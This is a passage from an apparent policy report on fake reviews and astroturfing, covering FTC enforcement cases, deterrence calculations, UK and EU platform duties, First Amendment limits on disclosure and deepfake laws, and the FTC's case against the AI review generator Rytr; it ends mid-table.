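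The cost of compliance was also disputed. An advertising trade association surveyed its members, but only 18 answered the first survey and 19 the second, and the official in charge of the hearing found the evidence insufficient to show whether the costs would be small. The FTC calculated that if the owners of all 25.7 million affected small businesses spent an hour checking their practices, it would cost $861 million, or about $33 per business. It expected most owners not to do this check.

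### The cases so far

For more than a year the rule produced little visible enforcement. The FTC had sued Growth Cave, a seller of online business training, but that case was mainly about false promises of income. On 22 December 2025 the agency sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name. Inside Privacy called these letters the first public enforcement action under the rule. DLA Piper (2025) read them as a sign that the FTC meant to look for violations of the rule, not just add it to cases about other matters. That month the agency also withdrew its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could generate reviews.

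The next case concerned TruHeight, which sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller, including a $120 kit. In April 2026, the FTC alleged that the company's employees had posed as customers and written several thousand five-star reviews on its website. It also alleged that bots had run fake profiles that posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. Ferguson and Meador (2026), in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, add that some real customers got their money back, or 10% off their next order, for leaving five stars on sites such as Amazon.

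The complaint relied on the rule, but the reviews and comments were only part of the case. The FTC also said that TruHeight had no good evidence that its products worked, only one small, flawed study of a single product. The proposed settlement imposed a $4 million judgment and suspended part of it because the company and its two owners could not pay in full. The final order requires them to pay $750,000, according to the FTC.

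In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area business that sells home repairs. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the business posed as thousands of local firms, giving one supposed electrician the address of a doughnut shop and a heating company the address of a town fountain. Most calls allegedly went to overseas representatives, who sold memberships or visits and usually passed the work to other contractors. The complaint also alleges that the business took tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 people.

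The business, its staff or others acting for it allegedly invented many of the customers as well. "Adani Electrical Services", whose address was a wine bar, had 37 reviews. Two came from "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", whose profile pictures showed a professor in North Carolina and a former executive in Virginia. Neither name appeared in the business's customer database. Their absence is much stronger evidence than the five replies South Coast received about its emails, and investigators could establish it by searching that one list.

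The complaint invokes the rule and seeks fines, but the rule cannot cover everything in it. One of the suspicious reviews dates from around January 2024, about nine months before the rule took effect. For reviews from before then, the government has to rely on the general ban on deception and on state law.

Two later cases also involve reviews, but it is less clear whether they involve the rule. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail using intimate images). Smalley (2026) reported that the firm allegedly took at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026. Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) mentions "deceptive review practices" but does not specify whether anyone made up reviews.

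The largest payment came a month later, when the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million. The FTC alleged that it had suppressed negative reviews, broken delivery promises, made it hard to resolve complaints and misled customers about its suppliers and the origin of its cotton. The review allegation in Newsroom America's *SHEIN to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026) is about hiding real reviews, not inventing fake ones. SHEIN did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Neither article mentions the rule, and because the payment covers all the allegations, it doesn't show how much SHEIN paid for suppressing reviews.

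The FTC could act against companies that suppressed reviews before the rule existed. It made another clothing retailer, Fashion Nova, pay $4.2 million after alleging that the company had blocked reviews of fewer than four stars (FTC, 2022).

TruHeight and Premium Home Service are the clearest examples of the rule being used against invented reviews. Both businesses allegedly deceived customers about much more than their ratings. The rule may also encourage others to act. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports class actions under state laws in Florida, California and Illinois over some of the same practices, as well as complaints to the advertising industry's own regulator.

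### How large a fine would deter?

A seller who considers only money will compare what a fake review earns with what it is likely to cost. If the review brings in a profit of *G* and the seller has a chance *p* of paying a fine *F*, faking it stops being worthwhile when

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *p* > *G* / *F*.

If a fake review earns $10 and the fine is the maximum of $53,088, *p* has to be more than 0.019%, or about one in 5,300. Almost any regulator could reach that, it seems, but the FTC acknowledges that courts may impose much smaller fines. Courts must consider matters such as the company's ability to pay, and they also decide how to count violations.

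The TruHeight case shows how far the actual penalty can fall below the maximum. If "several thousand" reviews means 3,000, the maximum fines would total $159 million, but the company could not pay even $4 million. For each amount, the table shows how likely a seller would have to be to pay it before a $10 fake review stopped being worthwhile.

| Cost per fake review | Where the figure comes from | Chance needed to deter |
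|---|---|---|
| $53,088 | The legal maximum | 0.019% |
| $1,333 | TruHeight's $4 million judgment | 0.75% |
| $250 | The $750,000 TruHeight has to pay | 4% |
| $10 | Giving back the profit | 100% |
| 59 cents | The average payment in the net neutrality settlements | Impossible |

The TruHeight figures overstate the penalty for fake reviews because the money also settles the claims about children's height. The money was for refunds, and a company that only has to return what it gained has little to lose by faking reviews. The $10 earned per review is only an assumption. The first few reviews of a new product may be worth far more than the thousandth, and if a review earned $100, all the chances in the table would have to be ten times higher.

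The real chance of paying a fine is probably tiny. Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews worldwide in 2023. If the FTC's cases covered 10,000 fake reviews a year, that would be one for every 25,000 that Amazon blocked, or 0.004%. At that rate, even the maximum fine would be about five times too small to offset the $10 that a fake review earns. This comparison is rough, because many of the blocked reviews had nothing to do with American shoppers and a blocked review earns its seller nothing. But it suggests that the FTC cannot rely on large fines alone. A shop can reduce the gain from fake reviews by deleting them before they earn $10.

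### What happened when Amazon deleted reviews

The best-known study of this market is *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio. They followed private Facebook groups in which sellers recruited reviewers for about 1,500 products on Amazon. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and sent the seller proof. The seller refunded the price, usually through PayPal, and sometimes added a few dollars. The purchase looked ordinary to Amazon because the refund took place elsewhere.

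Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products. This suggests that many of these products were poor and disappointed real customers. If fake reviews merely helped good new products get noticed, as a defender could argue, the later reviews should have been better.

Amazon deleted many of the purchased reviews, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had already made the extra sales. In early 2020 it deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers who happened to start buying reviews shortly before then benefited less than others, which is good evidence that quick deletion reduces the profit from faking. A platform that deletes the same reviews three months later can report the same number of deletions but helps shoppers much less.

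Requiring a purchase also seems to help. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor. Hotels with an independent hotel next door had relatively more bad reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. Independent owners have more to gain from sabotaging a neighbour than managers at large chains do, so the difference probably came from fake reviews. The study did not identify individual fakes, but other causes of bad reviews, such as a poor location, should have affected both websites.

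### Making the platform responsible

Britain has gone further than the United States by giving platforms duties of their own. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, bans writing or commissioning fake reviews and hiding that a review was paid for. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's consumer regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

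If a broker posts many fake reviews of Harrow's bottle on a shop's website, the American rule applies to the broker and perhaps to Harrow. Under the British law, the shop may also have to explain what it did to stop the reviews. This changes how the regulator can deter fakes. It no longer has to find thousands of small sellers, many of them abroad, and can ask one large company how it looks for fake reviews, how quickly it acts and what happens to sellers who buy them.

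The British regulator had already obtained promises from the two largest platforms in an investigation it began under older law. In 2025 Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had used fake reviews. Amazon agreed the same year to act against sellers who hijack the reviews of other products, the practice the FTC had left out of its rule.

A platform facing a large fine may delete honest reviews as well. It loses little by removing a real customer's angry review of a plumber, and the customer may never find out. "Reasonable" steps therefore have to include a way to appeal. The American exemption avoids this problem, but it leaves platforms free to decide how hard they look for fake reviews.

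The European Union's duty is narrower. Since May 2022, businesses that show reviews have had to tell consumers whether and how they make sure that the reviewers used or bought the product. They must not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. But a shop can comply by saying that it doesn't check, which is honest but does little to help shoppers who look only at the star ratings. Before the duty took effect, European authorities examined 223 websites and could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure their reviews were authentic.

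### Influencers who do not mention the payment

Checking for invented customers does not catch paid recommendations from real people with real followers. The Consumer Review Rule requires disclosure mainly from company insiders, such as managers and employees. An outside influencer who accepts money to praise Harrow's bottle usually falls under the Endorsement Guides and the general law instead, unless the praise misrepresents their experience.

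The evidence suggests that these disclosure duties have changed behaviour only a little. In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler analysed more than 100 million Twitter posts about brands. They estimated that 96% of sponsored posts did not disclose the sponsorship, and that this share fell only slightly even as regulators became stricter. The figure depends on their method for recognising sponsored posts, because hidden payments can't be observed directly, but nondisclosure would still be common even if the true share were much lower.

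In 2024, a check by the European Commission and national authorities found something similar. Of 576 influencers, 97% published commercial content, but only one in five consistently said it was advertising. Neither study can show what would have happened without rules. But they make it hard to believe that a duty to disclose works by itself, especially when followers cannot see the payment and a platform has no reason to look for it.

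### What AI text changes

An AI-written review still requires a purchase if the shop accepts reviews only from buyers. Suppose Harrow's bottle sells for $25, costs $8 to make and earns the shop a 15% commission. If Harrow refunds a recruited buyer in full, it loses the $8 bottle and the $3.75 commission, so the review costs $11.75 before any reward. A fake review that earns $10 therefore loses money even if nobody catches it. A language model could write the text for less than a cent, but the recruits were already writing it for nothing.

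Sellers can reduce this cost through "brushing", in which they order their own products from accounts they control and mail something nearly worthless to a stranger's address. The shop records a sale and a delivery, and the seller keeps the real product. But each order still needs an account, an address and a parcel, which a language model doesn't supply.

The effect is much greater where no purchase is necessary. Premium Home Service's supposed customers did not have to show a search engine any proof that the company had done work for them. A business with thousands of fake branches needs thousands of different customers, and a language model can invent them in an afternoon. Local services are also hard to verify because customers often pay the tradesperson directly, so the platform has no record of the payment.

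Even a verified buyer may not know whether the product is any good. The FTC charged Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, with falsely claiming that its reviews came from people who had experienced the product. Sitejabber had collected ratings from real customers when they ordered, before anything arrived. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* notes that the FTC brought the case under the general ban on deception and also accused the company of giving others the means to deceive. Shops can avoid this problem by asking for reviews only after delivery, but they cannot see a refund that a seller sends through PayPal.

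AI text may also make it harder to prove that a company should have known its reviews were fake. Several of the warning signs the FTC lists depend on bad writing, such as unnatural language, vague praise or a mention of the wrong product. A broker who uses a language model can avoid all of these, and Harrow can truthfully say that the reviews looked real. The remaining signs are facts outside the text, such as when the reviews arrived and whether the reviewers appear in the sales records. A company that buys reviews should have to keep the list of who received the product and when, so that an investigator can check it against the names on the reviews.

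## Why is a fake political campaign harder to punish than a fake review?

The FTC can seek a fine of up to $53,088 if Harrow invents a customer who loves its bottle, but no federal rule sets a comparable fine for inventing a resident who hates the bottle deposit, even though the second lie may affect many more people. The main reason is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Courts give advertising limited protection and political speech the most. They have still let governments find out who pays for political campaigns, and they would probably accept a ban on forging people's names. Laws that require labels on AI-generated political content have done badly in court.

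### Two kinds of speech

Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale. Since the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, misleading commercial speech has had no constitutional protection, so a government can ban it. A fake review that Harrow writes for its own bottle is misleading advertising.

Harrow's letters against the deposit are political speech, even though the company's motive is still money. In 1978 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred corporations from spending money to influence referendums, reasoning that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in the table.

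| What the law does | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| Bans a misleading advertisement | That the advertisement is misleading |
| Restricts a truthful advertisement | A substantial interest, which the law directly serves without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| Makes an advertiser add undisputed facts | That the duty is reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception, and not too burdensome |
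| Makes people reveal political spending or donations ("exacting scrutiny") | An important interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Restricts political speech by its content, or dictates its wording ("strict scrutiny") | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

The harm from a fake review is also easier to identify, because a shopper who believes it can lose $25 on a bad bottle. An official who believes Harrow's letters loses nothing personally, and the letters express an opinion, which can't be false.

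### Who is paying?

In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress can make people disclose that they are paying for letters to its members. Prosecutors had charged a Texas farm organisation and three men with breaking a 1946 lobbying law while campaigning for higher farm prices. They alleged that some of the unreported money was spent on getting people to write to Congress. The Court upheld the duty to disclose by five votes to three, but only for direct communication with Congress, which it said included pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign".

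The Court reasoned that legislators need to know who is behind the pressure on them. Otherwise special interests could drown out the public while "masquerading as proponents of the public weal". That phrase describes astroturfing well, three decades before Bentsen named it. Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought the law was too vague, but he did not deny that Congress could expose the hidden sponsors of people who claim to speak for the public.

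In 1995 Congress replaced the 1946 law with the present one, which does not cover grassroots campaigns. The gap in federal disclosure for letters to Congress is therefore largely a political choice. *Harriss* did not settle whether Congress may also require reports from people who spend money persuading the general public, and it did not concern letters to agencies or town councils.

Later decisions on elections also support disclosure. *Citizens United* (2010) let corporations and unions spend unlimited amounts on election advertising, but eight of the nine justices upheld rules that required the sponsors of such advertising to name themselves and report what they spent. The Court reasoned that disclosure helps voters judge a message without preventing anyone from speaking.

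The Court is more suspicious when a state collects names in bulk. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, supposedly to help catch fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), noting that the state did not use the lists to start investigations. The state could have asked for them when it had a reason to investigate. The lists were confidential, but some had leaked, according to UC Davis School of Law's *SCOTUS Invalidates California Political Donor Disclosure Requirements*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, suggested that the ruling could endanger the disclosure of campaign contributions too, as SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reported.

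The Court had mentioned subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, as one alternative, but these now carry risks too. New Jersey's attorney general demanded donor information from First Choice, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. In April 2026 the justices unanimously held that the demand had burdened the group's freedom of association before any court enforced it, so First Choice can challenge the subpoena in federal court (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*). An attorney general who wants to know whether Harrow paid for a supposed residents' group should expect a similar lawsuit, and would be wise to ask only about that campaign's funding.

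### Margaret McIntyre's leaflets

On 27 April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them on a home computer, and signed some with her own name and others as "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". A school official complained, and the state fined her $100 for distributing campaign literature without the name and address of the person responsible.

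McIntyre died before the case ended, but her executor continued it and won. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". *The Federalist Papers* argued for adopting the Constitution under the pen name "Publius". The Court had already struck down a Los Angeles ban on anonymous handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960), a case about leaflets urging a boycott of shops accused of discrimination. Anonymity can protect authors from retaliation and stop readers from dismissing an argument because they dislike its author.

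McIntyre's signature was a little like astroturf, because it suggested a group when she had produced the leaflets herself, with some help from her son and a friend. The Court did not treat this as a deception that justified the fine. Anyone proposing a general ban on making support look larger than it is would therefore have to explain why it should cover Harrow and not McIntyre.

Money is one possible answer. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), the Court distinguished an author's name on a personal leaflet from a report of political spending, which reveals "far less information" about what somebody thinks. It also said that an unknown citizen's name tells readers almost nothing about the leaflet. Harrow's name on a campaign against a bottle deposit would tell them more. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that a state might require speakers to identify themselves "in other, larger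 circumstances". Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have upheld the fine and pointed out that every state except California had some law of this kind.

### When a government may punish a lie

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. A federal law made such claims a crime, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Six justices voted against the law, and four of them rejected the idea that the First Amendment generally doesn't protect false statements.

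The same four justices accepted many narrower laws against lying, including those on fraud, perjury, false statements to federal officials and impersonating an officer. These laws protect something more specific than the truth, such as a victim's money or the working of a court, whereas Alvarez had apparently gained nothing from his boast.

This explains why New York could pursue the lead generators in the net neutrality case without restricting anybody's opinion. The firms had used real people's names without consent and sold the results as genuine. A vendor that does this to Harrow also commits ordinary commercial fraud against its customer, even when the product is political. But a sponsor who knowingly buys fake residents hasn't been cheated, so a prosecutor has to find another victim.

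### Deepfake laws in court

The closest recent test of rules on AI and politics comes from laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. More than half the states have such a law, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, cited in The Washington Times (2026). Judges have struck down two that resemble a rule requiring AI labels.

California's AB 2839 covered deceptive digital content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. It let anyone who received such content sue, and allowed parody only with a label. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. He also rejected the label requirement, because "a mandatory disclaimer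 for parody or satire would kill the joke". He suggested that a law might survive if it dealt only with lies about when, where or how to vote, or with false speech that actually caused voter intimidation.

Hawaii's Act 191 covered ballot issues as well as candidates. It required a label at least as large as the largest text in an image, or one that stayed on screen for the whole of a video. One of its challengers, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's governor, Josh Green, and another of Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". O'Brien preferred not to post the images if they needed a label. In *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that an exemption for labelled content does not save such a law, because forcing people to add a message also regulates what they say.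 *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked the act.

Neither decision binds courts in other states, and Mendez's order protects only the people and the website that sued. Minnesota can still enforce its own law, which makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in the 90 days before an election (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because a state legislator who opposed it had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The social media company X has brought a separate challenge, and a judge denied its request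 for an early ruling in its favor because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025).

States have also had trouble imposing duties on platforms. Judge Mendez struck down California's AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). The decision was based on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

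Courts can block even a duty to publish information. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because the reports were not advertising and made companies take positions on disputed subjects. In a separate case, it found that the risk assessments required by California's children's design code probably violated the First Amendment, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In March 2026, however, it let several other parts of that code take effect while the case continues, Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports. A duty to publish the number of fake accounts a platform removes might be legally safer than a duty to explain its disinformation policy, because the platform wouldn't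 have to express an opinion.

### Three model clauses

Suppose a state legislature is considering three clauses against astroturfing:

- Anyone who spends more than $25,000 in a quarter on getting the public to contact state officials must register and report the amount and the firms it hired.
- Nobody may knowingly send a public official a message in the name of a real person who has not agreed to it.
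- Nobody may publish political text, images or audio made with AI without a label saying so.

The registration clause would probably survive a court challenge. *Harriss* supports it for letters to legislators, and the threshold is far above what McIntyre spent on leaflets. Harrow's front group, "Neighbours Against the Deposit", is harder to cover. If the clause made the group name all its donors, it would resemble California's failed rule for charities. If it covered only people who gave money for this campaign, Harrow could make a general donation and hope nobody connected the two. Legislators can reduce this problem by including donors who helped to plan the campaign, but a rule narrow enough to survive will still allow some evasion.

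The clause would be riskier if it made residents name Harrow in their own letters, because it would dictate what private citizens write to their government. Requiring the sponsor to identify itself in its invitation would be safer. In Tennessee, the text message that Ashley Smith received could have named Flock, and Smith could still have written whatever she liked.

The ban on using people's names has the best chance of surviving in court. It applies whatever opinion the letter expresses, and it protects an identifiable person as well as the official who receives the message. Ohio had a separate ban on campaign statements made in someone else's name without permission. The Court in *McIntyre* did not rule on that ban, but pointed to it as a more direct way to fight fraud than outlawing anonymous leaflets. Limiting the clause to messages sent to officials also matters, because a ban covering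 everything on the internet could catch O'Brien's joke picture of Trump endorsing Green.

This clause would not stop Harrow from inventing residents. A legislature might extend it to invented people, but that would also cover pseudonyms such as "Publius". The best argument for extending it is that a pseudonym only hides who is speaking, while inventing 1,000 residents also deceives an official about how many people are speaking. The justices in *Alvarez* accepted laws against lying to federal officials, so a ban limited to formal submissions seems defensible, though the Supreme Court has not decided such a case. The same ban would be much harder to defend on social media, where pseudonyms are normal and nobody is officially counting speakers.

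The AI-label clause would probably fail in court. It is broader than the laws that failed in California and Hawaii, which covered only content that could fool a reasonable person. Like a filter for AI text, it would catch an honest shopkeeper who used a chatbot but miss a forger who wrote without one. A court could easily point to the ban on using people's names as a less restrictive alternative. A label on paid political advertising would be easier to defend, since the Court already accepts requirements that such ads name their sponsors, but most astroturfing does not present itself as advertising.

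### The case against disclosure

Civil-liberties groups' most serious argument is that even a well-written disclosure law exposes people to retaliation. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership lists of the civil rights group NAACP, whose members had lost jobs and faced violence when their membership became known. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the state could not have the names, and the later donor cases are based on that decision. A tenant who gives money to a campaign against a powerful landlord may have similar reasons to stay off a public register.

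Courts exempt groups from disclosure if they can show a "reasonable probability" of threats, harassment or reprisals. That helps, but a group must first gather evidence and pay a lawyer, and an exemption can't make a published name secret again. A registration law should let a group apply for the exemption before anything appears online. It could also leave out small donors, whose names are little help in identifying who controls a campaign.

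Paperwork is a separate burden, and it falls hardest on people without a compliance department. McIntyre's fine was only $100, but the case took six years. A spending threshold answers most of this objection, but a cheap AI-written campaign can stay below it. A legislature could therefore base the threshold on the number of messages a sponsor arranges as well as on spending, and exempt groups that rely on volunteers.

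The third worry is that people will avoid lawful speech for fear of breaking the law. In *Harriss* the Court thought this danger too remote to matter. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii treated O'Brien's decision to stay silent as a real injury, made worse by the number of people who could sue under Act 191. How much lawful speech a law deters depends mostly on whether speakers can tell that they are obeying it. A campaigner knows whether a resident agreed to a letter, but nobody can be sure how much help from a chatbot makes a letter AI-generated.

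Officials may also use disclosure powers against their political opponents. WHYY's *Supreme Court sides with N.J. anti-abortion center raising 1st Amendment fears* reports that the ACLU, which supports abortion rights, backed the free-speech concerns of the anti-abortion center First Choice. An attorney general of the other party could send a similar subpoena to an abortion-rights group. This risk is a good reason to make investigators show some evidence of forgery or hidden payment before they ask for names, but it doesn't justify letting sponsors forge letters.

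### Washington against the states

States that regulate AI now also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state laws considered "onerous" to AI development, according to Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026). The order also directed agencies to withhold funding from some states and told the FTC to try to override state unfair-competition laws on AI. It exempted laws on child safety, data centre construction and government purchases of AI. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026.

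The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* lists bot-disclosure laws, which require automated accounts to identify themselves, among the laws at risk, but it names no lawsuit against one. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with a federal statute or regulation, and Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules. Alston & Bird point out that states have kept passing new ones.

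The registration clause and the ban on using people's names do not mention AI, so an order about AI laws gives the task force little reason to challenge them. The label clause would be an obvious target, and the task force could reuse the arguments of the satirists who won in California and Hawaii.

### How Europe strikes the balance

European courts also protect political speech and anonymity, but they more often weigh them against other interests case by case. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may restrict speech if the restriction has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an Austrian newspaper that judges had ordered to identify people who posted hostile comments about politicians. The court found that the Austrian judges should first have weighed the commenters'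 anonymity against the politicians' interests. They could still have ordered disclosure after doing so.

This approach leaves more room for duties on companies. The EU already requires political ads to name their sponsors. Its Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess every year how their services might spread manipulation, and to give approved researchers access to data, as The Regulatory Review describes. An American state that demanded the same assessments would probably have to defend them under strict scrutiny, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

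But European judges don't accept every transparency law. Hungary required civil-society groups that received more than a certain amount from abroad to register, describe themselves as foreign-supported and disclose information about their donors. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary. The court accepted that transparency about funding could be a legitimate aim, but found that Hungary had treated foreign money as suspicious in itself, without showing that the groups covered by the law were a real threat.

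## Should companies that supply the writing tools be liable?

A sponsor can hide behind several contractors, and the people who run its campaign may be abroad. The company whose software wrote the messages is often easier to find, and it may have records of every customer. In 2024 the FTC tried to hold one such company responsible for fake reviews that customers could write with its software. The agency settled the case but cancelled the settlement a year later.

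### What Rytr sold

Rytr sold subscriptions to AI software that wrote 43 kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and story plots. In April 2021 it added product reviews. The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in September 2024, describes how this feature worked. A user chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed a few words and received up to three reviews. When one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the software produced a review in which a happy dog owner said their pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat, none of which the user had mentioned.

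Rytr let subscribers generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. According to its records, 24 subscribers each generated more than 10,000. One generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 70 seconds.

The FTC concluded that the feature had almost no legitimate use. It charged Rytr with giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. It also charged that the service was an unfair practice, meaning one likely to cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

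### Supplying the means to deceive

This second theory is a century old. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, traced its history in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against Winsted Hosiery, which had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the truth. The Court held it responsible anyway, for giving the shops a way to defraud their customers.

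The FTC later used the theory against companies that made punch boards, a kind of lottery game, for shops to use in illegal promotions. In a 1963 case, a clockmaker had licensed its famous trademark to a firm that used it to mislead buyers about who made the clocks. The clockmaker was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it.

Ferguson accepted that a supplier can be liable if its product has no real use except deception, or if it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use the product to deceive. But he argued that Rytr's software had honest uses, and that the FTC's theory would cover anyone who sells pencils, printers or word processors. He compared the software to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 although people could use it to copy television programmes illegally. He also thought the case endangered free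 speech, because the FTC was punishing a company for a product that helps people speak.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), the other dissenting commissioner stressed the lack of evidence, noting that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak also defended the invented details. She argued that a draft mentioning shedding might remind a dog owner that the pet has been shedding more, and the owner could then correct the draft and publish a more useful review.

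The FTC approved its settlement with Rytr 3–2 in December 2024. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid nothing, but for 20 years it could not sell any service "dedicated to" generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

By the end of 2025 the three commissioners in the majority had left. On 22 December, Ferguson and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement. They wrote in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation. The White House had told the agency to look for such burdens in its old orders, and Inside Privacy reported that this was the first order the FTC changed as a result.

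### Was the FTC right to drop the case?

The legal objection is mostly right about the FTC's case against Rytr. The agency found no published review and never alleged that Rytr knew what its heaviest users were doing. The majority should have foreseen this problem. Earlier in 2024, the FTC had removed a similar clause from a rule on impersonation after commenters warned that it would punish suppliers who knew nothing about the fraud. The replacement it proposed covered only suppliers who knew or had reason to know about the fraud.

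But the same facts could have supported a narrower case. Unlike a pencil maker, who can't know what customers write, Rytr had records of how many reviews each subscriber ordered and what they were about. If investigators had found some of the 39,200 handbag reviews on shopping sites, they could have argued that Rytr had reason to know what that subscriber was doing. They could then have accused Rytr of continuing to serve an obvious faker, without challenging the feature itself. That accusation is much closer to the clockmaker's case.

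Holyoak's dog owner needs one draft, or perhaps three, so the example is a good defence of the feature but does little to justify unlimited use. A safer version could ask customers what happened and write only from their answers. That would keep most of the benefit for people who find writing hard.

The policy objection is weaker. Ferguson and Meador reasoned that an order based on no violation protects nobody, so any burden it imposes is undue. That argument depends entirely on the legal one. If the complaint had been sound, they would have had to weigh the burden against the harm from fake reviews, and they gave no figures for either. The burden on Rytr also looks small, since it had withdrawn the feature before the FTC announced the case and could keep selling tools for other kinds of text. *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, by lawyers at Parker Poe,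 describes the ban as covering any AI product capable of generating reviews, but the order's wording was narrower, and a general writing assistant could have stayed on sale.

Holyoak made a better version of the innovation argument, that other companies watch settlements and may abandon useful products to avoid being next. The majority tried to reassure those companies. In letters to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC (2024) denied that every company offering to generate reviews would be breaking the law. This might not have reassured a cautious start-up much, because the FTC did not explain how many reviews would be too many.

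No court ruled on the theory. The FTC and Rytr agreed to the settlement and later agreed to end it, so Parker Poe warns that a future commission could try again. For now the agency is concentrating on companies that publish fake reviews. It sent its ten warning letters under the Consumer Review Rule on the same day it released Rytr from the settlement.

### From chatbots to identity brokers

Rytr is only one kind of supplier. The table arranges four kinds by how close they are to the deception.

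| Supplier | What it usually knows | What it could prevent | Innocent use that a ban would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, such as ChatGPT or Claude | The customer's instructions | Obvious requests for fake people | Ordinary writing by millions of users |
| Review or letter feature, such as Rytr's | The kind of text, and how much each account orders | Bulk orders and invented experiences | Help for people who find writing hard |
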